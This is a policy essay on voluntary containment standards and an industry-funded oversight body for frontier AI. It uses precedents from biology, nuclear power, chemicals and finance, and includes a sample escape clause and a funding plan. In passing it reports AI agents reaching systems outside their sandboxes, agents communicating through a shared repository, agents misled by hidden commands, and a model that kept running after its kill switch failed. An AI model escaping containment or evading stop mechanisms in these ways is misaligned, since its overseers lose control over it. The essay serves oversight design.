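The biologists' history supports this argument, because they followed their rules less strictly once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. A Harvard team followed the rules and took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it needed P4 facilities. Genentech, a young company, won the race in 1978 with a human gene it had assembled from chemicals. The rules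 treated synthetic DNA more leniently than natural human DNA. Congress considered several bills that would have bound private firms but passed none, so companies mostly followed the guidelines by choice.

Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can write a graded standard quickly, and that rivals will observe a short pause if they expect it to end. It is weaker evidence that companies will keep to a standard for years. Biologists could lose their grants, and companies would also need something to lose, perhaps a licence, a large contract or an insurance policy.

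### What an AI standard has to specify

The biologists regulated experiments, and an AI standard should likewise cover the training and testing of models that are not on sale, like the one mainly behind the July attack. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with companies on practices that could later feed into formal standards, and does not seek to mandate anything itself. The standard should also name the dangerous abilities it covers. The October letter from more than 400 scientists concerns models capable of cyberattacks. That narrow scope makes it easier to agree on but leaves out models that could help design a pathogen.

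Within that scope, the standard needs capability levels, so that weak models do not face restrictions meant for strong ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the example of a checkpoint where a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate must pass specified alignment checks before its developer continues. A developer may not know when a model reaches such a level, since tests can miss abilities, so the standard also has to cover doubtful cases. OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in August 2026 is a useful precedent for these. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company did not wait for proof that the model had critical hacking abilities, and extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools once it decided that the model might have them.

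The standard then needs to set a degree of isolation for each level. The October signatories call for an air gap, and CNA reports that they want developers to act at once while governments work on formal oversight. OpenAI has moved some way towards their position and says it now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. The AI Security Institute, however, gave agents internet access in a hacking test to match what a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. A standard can allow such exceptions if someone outside the team running the test approves them and the connection reaches only what the test needs.

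Triggers are harder to write. In October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling accidents in AI training and testing, with definitions that a standard could borrow. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The word "uninstructed" is a problem because the agencies count an agent as instructed if an outsider has tricked it with a hidden command. That distinction may make sense for working out why an agent misbehaved, but it matters less for containment because the barrier failed either way.

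Somebody must also have the authority to declare that a trigger has been met. At OpenAI, an automated system passes likely breaches of critical boundaries to staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly requires staff to pause when in doubt. But every person involved works for OpenAI, whose own committees review the harder decisions. Under the American agencies' practices, the developer's leadership also decides whether it is satisfied enough to start or resume. Companies have reason to keep an expensive run going, so an outside evaluator should be able to declare a trigger as well.

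The last part, the conditions for resuming, is easy to neglect. Without them, a pause can end whenever a company becomes impatient, or never end at all. The AI Security Institute set such conditions after its own accident. In August it paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a fresh look at how it designs tests. On 1 October, the institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Outsiders could compare its promises with its report, although the institute was still judging itself.

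For training, the condition could be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a piece of work is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear engineers already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and learns from rewards.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers did not foresee.

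### A sample clause

A clause on escapes might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

> 1. This clause covers every model at Level 3 or above that the developer trains, tests or uses, including unreleased models. A model is at Level 3 if it completes at least half the tasks in the agreed hacking test with its safeguards switched off, or if the developer cannot show that it would complete fewer than half.
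> 2. An escape occurs when a model reaches a computer, network or account outside the list that the developer filed before the work began, whatever the reason.
> 3. When a monitor or an employee reports a possible escape, the duty officer has 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise the developer stops the affected run and every other run that relies on the same isolation.
> 4. The outside evaluator may also declare an escape. The developer stops work first and may appeal afterwards.
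> 5. Work resumes when the developer has found and repaired the fault, a separate team has tried for ten days to repeat the escape and failed, and the outside evaluator has confirmed both in writing.
> 6. A change that weakens this clause takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to any model already at Level 3.

The second paragraph defines an escape by where the model went, so nobody has to determine what the model intended or who instructed it. The third extends the stop to other runs because sandboxes may share a weakness. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents communicated through a software repository their sandboxes shared.

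Developers would probably object most to the lost time. If false alarms stopped a run for two hours every week, the developer would lose a little over 1% of its time, which seems tolerable. If there were one real escape in a three-month run, it would lose at least ten days, or about 11%. A company facing that loss might choose not to look very hard for escapes. The penalty for hiding an escape therefore has to exceed the loss from reporting it, and someone outside the company has to be able to notice.

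Monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. The company already pays for this, which suggests that a frontier developer can afford to comply with a clause requiring monitoring, at least after a bad scare.

### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models' weights from theft. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all sixteen. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights, the promise closest to containment, was 17%, and eleven companies scored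 zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. That is a limitation of the study, but a secret safeguard does little to persuade a rival that it is safe to hold back.

Later promises were more specific. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes how the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before a summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies joined afterwards. By the end of 2025, METR had found published policies from twelve companies, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one.

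Anthropic had gone further than most companies. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable for a single company, but it would achieve almost nothing as a rule for everyone, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, no company would have to pause.

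The pauses in the summer of 2026 are better evidence for voluntary restraint. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, hardened its research systems and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security reports that the new security requirements caused substantial costs and delays. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had acted on a commitment to step in when capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI acted partly because of early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" hacking level in the company's own policy, so a written threshold seems to have had some effect.

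The attack on Hugging Face was the other reason for the pause, and it is hard to know whether the threshold would have been enough without it. The pause was also short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August, and Astra began reaching customers on 3 September. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes another incident weeks later, on 20 September, in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a finished product is costly, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so. The failed switch shows why a standard should require developers to test their means of stopping a model.

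President Trump described the White House Accord, signed on 29 September, as "morally binding", according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. It had no deadlines until December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company should have formed an internal safety team and hired an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and should have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the January deadline. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The deadlines at least let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised, but they reveal much less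 about the quality of its controls, since each company will apparently set its own minimum.

The Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December after talks convened by King Charles III, are vaguer. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the ten principles. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), one is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a third, that developers and deployers should bear "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It is hard to name an experiment that any of these would require a company to cancel.

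The drafters would answer that they never meant to write a regulatory system. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomes the principles and lists what engineers still have to add, including who is accountable at each stage and how to intervene when something goes wrong. A containment standard would have to supply these missing parts.

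### Pausing alone and pacing together

Developers reasonably object that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. A company that is three months ahead can pause for at most three months before a rival that keeps working catches up, and the safety research it needs may take longer.

Many of the people building the technology seem to hold a similar view. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked in July for the tools to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

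Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a plan for this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His plan begins with giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company, and Anthropic has committed only to this step. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, which could include caps on computing power or on the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with others, including China.

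The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call within days. Elon Musk of xAI also suggested that rival laboratories test each other's models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The July attack counts against his argument, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid it.

A limit on the speed of AI development is harder to write into a standard than a duty to isolate AI systems. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as too fast, and then let outsiders in to measure how fast they are going.

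Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest a more modest approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Only if a company passed that threshold would it face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or the spread of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think the preparations are worth making anyway. They also want to avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage, as any standard must if those laboratories are to sign it.

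Critics who fear AI more than Amodei does think his plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic hopes to raise standards by example while staying at the front of the race. This encourages others to race, and he thinks setting an example doesn't justify that if even the best practices are inadequate. He has a point about the incentives, but even a company that agreed with him could not slow its rivals by leaving the race, and would still need a common rule.

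### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to slow AI development may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn "naked" agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering any justification, but when a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output, in which case a safety argument would probably not save it.

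A 1978 case shows how little a safety argument may help. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and a private association could not exempt itself just because it thought competition was unsafe.

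An agreement's wording and form strongly affect how easily companies can defend it. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend. A federal law on joint research offers partial protection. Companies that want to jointly limit computing power or the pace of training would probably need a government to broker the agreement or Congress to grant an exemption. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will require such support.

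Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", in which leading companies use safety to keep out newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the accusation more bluntly, arguing that only large, established companies could carry the burden of the rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, so suspicion of its motives is reasonable.

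The accusation is strongest against caps on computing power or speed, which could lock in the current ranking of companies. It is weaker against duties that begin at a certain level of capability, because a start-up with a modest model would have no duties until it reached that level. The start-up would still have to pay for secure facilities when it reached the frontier, though shared testing sites could reduce that cost.

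Much of a containment standard does not need an agreement between rivals. Scientists, a public agency or a standards body could publish the text, and each developer could adopt it separately and announce that it had. The sample clause requires a company to stop when its own barrier has failed, until it has repaired the fault. It sets no common timetable and no limit on output. Companies would still need legal advice, especially if they discussed with each other when to stop, but they could begin with isolation and triggers while Congress debates a waiver for the rest.

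### Signs that a standard is failing

A standard can fail without any company openly abandoning it, and undefined terms are an early sign of this. The White House Accord calls for controls that monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas", and two companies could satisfy that phrase with very different systems. A simple way to test the wording is to give several outsiders the text and the facts of a past accident, then ask each whether the company should have stopped. If their answers differ, the company can choose the one it prefers.

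Companies may also rewrite a trigger just as a model is about to reach it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its third level of security had to withstand, about a week before it released the first model it placed at that level. The month before, OpenAI had changed its own policy so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies published their changes and may have had good reasons for them, but a rule offers little protection if a company can loosen it just as it is about to apply.

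Revising a standard can be reasonable. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines repeatedly from 1978, after experts had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic and experiments had found less danger than many had feared. It proposed the changes publicly and took comments before adopting them. An AI developer that wants a looser rule could likewise publish its evidence and let outsiders challenge it before making the change. It could also keep the old rule for any model that has already crossed the rule's threshold.

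## Setting up an industry-funded oversight body

A developer that signs a containment standard will still want to judge its own compliance. If the government has too few engineers to judge it instead, the industry could fund a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public regulator. Nuclear operators, chemical companies and stockbrokers have all tried this, with very different results. Because members fund the body that disciplines them, its effectiveness depends heavily on what they lose by ignoring it.

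### How nuclear operators police each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the industry's equipment and its attitude to safety, and urged it to set and police its own standards. By December, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each company had a financial reason to make INPO work, even if its own plants were well run, because a second accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

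Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so no company gains an advantage by staying out. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what they see with INPO's written criteria. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

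Once a year, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gathers the chief executives and shows them how each other's plants have done. An executive with a poor rating has to face peers who understand what it means and whose own plants he is putting at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when setting premiums, so a company with a poor rating pays more. If a plant still doesn't improve, INPO can bypass its managers and go to the company's board, and as a last resort suspend the company's membership.

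INPO keeps the ratings from the public. This makes plant staff more willing to talk frankly to inspectors, but it also means outsiders have to take INPO's effectiveness largely on trust.

### Peach Bottom

This system faced its hardest test at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed little. On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

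The company treated the scandal mainly as a problem with its operators. INPO blamed senior management, and its president, Zack Pate, said so in a scathing letter to the company in January 1988. Within months, both the company's president and its chairman had left. The first of the two reactors restarted in spring 1989.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to his first explanation for INPO's success, that companies will accept a good deal of interference if they expect to suffer for each other's accidents. But peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant. Rees therefore gives much of the credit to the NRC, since companies listened to INPO partly because they knew the regulator might deal with them if INPO could not. The NRC benefited too, since it could close a plant but was badly placed to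 tell a board of directors to replace its executives.

American reactors did run much better in the following decades. They produced less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Both organizations also missed the acid corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's lid by the time workers discovered it in 2002.

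INPO would also be hard to copy for AI because frontier developers compete for the same customers. In the 1980s, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they worked. An engineer borrowed from a rival AI developer could take what they learned back to their employer. An AI body would therefore need its own inspectors, who would cost more and might know less about the newest systems.

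### Chemical companies and credit raters

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the chemical industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Its members had to commit to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public, but they reported their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

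Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that American chemical plants had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Plants owned by members started out dirtier than the others and improved no faster, and in some of their estimates improved more slowly.

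Companies chose whether to join, so this was not a controlled experiment, and emissions are a poor guide to whether a plant is likely to explode. However, a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger matched members with similar non-members, using data up to 2001, and found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16%. A likely explanation is that companies with bad records gain the most from a good reputation, and Responsible Care offered one without much checking. The association later required its members to get outside certification.

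Outside checking is unreliable if the company being checked can choose its checker. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate how safe those securities were, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had official recognition, and banking rules relied on their ratings, but no public body checked whether the ratings were reliable.

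### How FINRA works

AI executives usually cite a different financial precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

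The strength of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA, so expulsion can end its business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rule changes, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to court.

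This supervision also gives FINRA legal protection. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that stock exchanges could fix commission rates without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates. An AI body with a comparable public supervisor would be better protected from antitrust claims than a private body without one. It would also have to accept the supervisor's limits. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not hold that much power on its own.

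FINRA has made serious mistakes. A committee of its board concluded in 2009 that examiners had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. FINRA is still a much stronger model than Responsible Care, because a broker can't simply leave.

### Hassabis's framework

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and now chairs it, proposed an oversight body for AI modelled on FINRA on 14 July 2026. According to TechCentral, the government would back the body and the laboratories would pay for it. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. It would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the whole industry down if necessary.

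At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The rules would cover every frontier model, foreign or American, open or closed, but would exempt start-ups and academic projects. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the framework within a day.

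In its first phase, Hassabis's body could not expel a firm from its market, as FINRA can. He expects developers to volunteer partly because being tested would mark them as important, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Prestige may well attract a laboratory that is proud of its safeguards, as it attracted chemical companies to Responsible Care. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that international financial bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real consequences.

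The timing is a weakness too, since a review in the month before release would have missed the model behind most of the July attack. Hassabis also does not explain how an American body would make a Chinese company submit its models. The founder of Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, argued that security comes from giving everyone access, and had just published his latest model for anyone to download.

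### Has the Standards Authority been launched?

By early December 2026, nobody had announced the new body's launch. Hassabis's framework, the companies' own plan and the White House Accord are separate, but the press has covered them in quick succession, so reports about the body are easy to misread.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the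 body's enforcement powers had not been set out.

Accounts of its leadership also differ. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese summary of the same report, lists him as one of several candidates and says the companies had not yet contacted all of them. On 2 December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found that the autumn's calls for oversight had so far produced no new laws or real enforcement. The companies could still meet their target, but the body does not yet have a chief executive or published rules, so it cannot oversee anyone.

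The plan has also lost its most important part, federal oversight. The companies originally wanted it, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. According to 李, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The body now planned would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out what the companies' earlier promises require, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

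### What would make a developer obey

| Body | Can a company stay out? | What a failing member can lose | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | In practice, no | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance, finally membership | NRC, which can close a plant |
| FINRA | Not if it sells securities to the public | Money, or its right to do business | SEC |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Very little | None supervising the programme |
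| Credit raters before 2008 | It could choose another rater | A good rating, until it found one elsewhere | Official recognition, but little checking |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Apparently, yes | Not yet decided | None |

As currently planned, the Authority looks more like Responsible Care than like INPO or FINRA. To deter breaches, it would need to be able to make members lose something substantial. If a developer expects to gain $200 million by skipping a test and launching early, and the Authority catches one in four such breaches, only a fine above $800 million would deter the developer. A voluntary body would struggle to collect such a fine because the developer could resign instead of paying.

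The founders could partly bind members by contract. Each member could deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks the rules or leaves without several years' notice. Large customers could require developers to be members before buying from them. These arrangements would keep members in the body, but they would not constrain a developer that never joined.

A public authority would have to deal with that developer. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which already tests frontier models. But people in the industry doubt that it has the money or expertise for the job. Its director resigned in July after three months, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026).

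The Commerce Department used a power similar to the NRC's in June, when it forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. But a power that the government might use against any company, without explaining why, gives companies no particular reason to obey an industry body. Commerce could change this by stating that it would normally not act against a developer whose model the Authority had examined and found compliant, and that it would look closely at developers that refused examination. It would still need to keep the right to intervene in either case, as the NRC did.

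### The Council on Foreign Relations' five questions

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, describes the design in more detail than anything the companies have released. Two of its three authors, Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, used to advise federal agencies on AI, and the third, Kat Duffy, studies digital policy. They think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they see five unresolved questions.

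An industry-funded oversight body must first be independent of the industry, and credit rating agencies are a warning of what can happen when it isn't. FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public members more board seats than industry members. That may not be enough, because public members can gradually acquire interests of their own that differ from the public's, a problem that has been called "composition drift".

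The oversight body would face a national security problem that FINRA does not, because brokers' accounts contain no military secrets, while testing a model might reveal that it can break into power stations. It would hold such findings about every leading laboratory, along with early access to their models, which would make it a prime target for spies. Working too closely with intelligence agencies would turn it into one of them without the usual protections, but keeping too much distance might leave dangerous abilities unexamined until an adversary finds them. One partial solution would be to publish whether a model passed and what the developer had to change, and keep the method of attack secret. INPO publishes less, but it never had to win over a public that was already suspicious of it.

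An oversight body also needs legitimacy at home and abroad. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the verdict of an American organisation funded by American companies. Americans who worry about jobs and privacy might not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear. Their complaint is fair, but adding jobs and privacy would overstretch a small staff. A body set up to enforce containment would do better to say plainly that it does not deal with those issues.

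The Authority would need access to developers' models and people who can test them properly. Developers currently give evaluators access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can decline. The Authority's membership contract could require them to provide ongoing access, which would be a real gain even without a law. Finding qualified testers will be harder, since most of them already work for the companies.

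It is also unclear whether anyone can measure what the body is supposed to judge. Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate is a poor guide to a system that changes after the inspection. INPO can visit a plant every two years because a reactor changes slowly, but an AI body would have to reassess a system after every substantial update. It should report a range of possible results when it cannot justify a single rating.

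### Separating standards, infrastructure and evaluation

The same authors propose splitting the work into three functions, with separate organisations and funding for each. The first, defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no money from AI companies. The second is building shared testing equipment, which the companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs common benchmarks. The third is evaluating the models.

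It makes sense to keep standard-setting separate from company funding because honest inspectors can't make up for a biased standard. If the standard allows a model to reach the open internet during tests, even an honest evaluator will have to pass a model with that access. Shared equipment is safer for companies to fund, because outsiders can examine it and all the companies benefit from its accuracy.

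The planned Authority would combine at least parts of all three. It would write standards and certify the people who check compliance with them, and it might also test models itself, apparently all with its founders' money. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a separate technical effort called Appia, which will turn international standards into specific criteria that third parties can check. Such work could be useful to any evaluator, but under the strict rule in the Council's proposal, it could not be used to decide what counts as safe if AI companies paid for it.

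Governments can afford to fund a standards body neutrally, because writing standards takes far fewer people and computers than testing models. Britain set up its Centre for AI Measurement, which develops standards and testing tools, with £10.5 million, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. A few governments could easily share a cost of that size. Charities could help, but some of the largest gifts in this field come from people who made their fortunes at AI companies, and a donation from an Anthropic founder, for example, would hardly be neutral.

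### The case against the Authority

Meta rejects the idea. According to ETV Bharat's summary of its position, no single public or private entity should govern AI, and each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Huang similarly regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve. This approach leaves out those who never bought the product. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought the agents that attacked it and had no say in how OpenAI tested them.

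Meta has a stronger objection to who would write the rules. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models. On current expectations, Meta and many open-source developers would escape the first round of assessments, but as their models improved, they could become subject to thresholds set by three of their competitors. Offering Meta a vote on the standards before they apply to it would address part of this objection, and having neutral standard-setters would address more of it.

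David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a related objection to Dario Amodei's proposals for mandatory audits and evaluators. He argues that, unlike large laboratories, the many companies that adapt small models for business use cannot afford the fixed costs. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would cover some of these companies, though safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

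Civil-society groups have the opposite objection. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a public regulator set the standards, with companies contributing evidence. The regulator could tighten the standards but never loosen them. This would prevent the kind of quiet loosening that companies have done with their own policies, but it would also preserve rules that turned out to be pointless. The NIH could not have relaxed its DNA guidelines under such a system. The blueprint's only safeguard against this is that the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

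Trust in the companies has also weakened. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people signed a statement in November, organised by the Center itself, accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" while it races towards superintelligence. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren drew a similar lesson from Nvidia's troubles, saying that Congress has to pass laws because technology executives cannot be trusted to police themselves.

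Some of the companies partly agree. Even before Hassabis published his framework, Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. On 30 November, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He is right, but President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January will still need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. An industry body could do useful work in the meantime if its founders design it for a regulator to take over and do not use it to argue against having one.

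### A levy of one tenth of one per cent

A levy on revenue is the simplest way to pay for the body. In the summer and early autumn of 2026, press reports based on unnamed sources put the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion. A levy of 0.1% would raise about $135 million a year.

The levy would give the new body roughly twice the initial annual budget of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which started with £100 million over two years (about $65 million a year at $1.30 to the pound). INPO spent around $100 million a year and had about 400 staff in 2010, when it inspected 104 reactors. An AI body would have far fewer members to inspect, but its staff and equipment would be more expensive.

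The money might go as follows. The amounts are only illustrations.

| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 180 technical staff at $450,000 each, including overheads | $81 million |
| Computing power for tests | $25 million |
| Secure buildings and networks | $12 million |
| Accident reports, legal work and appeals | $10 million |
| Reserve | $7 million |
| **Total** | **$135 million** |

A staff of 180 would allow 30 people for each of the six developers. That is enough to keep a small team permanently at every company and send specialists in hacking and biology wherever they are needed, but not to repeat every test a developer runs. Salaries would be well below what the best researchers can earn at the companies, so the body would have to attract people who care about the work or want a few years away from the race to develop AI.

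A levy makes the body dependent on the companies that pay it. If one company provided $70 million of the $135 million, it could cripple the body by refusing to pay. Members should therefore commit to several years of funding and pay each year in advance, and the body should build its reserve up to a full year's spending. Payments must not depend on how many models the body examines or what it finds, since that was the credit rating agencies' mistake.

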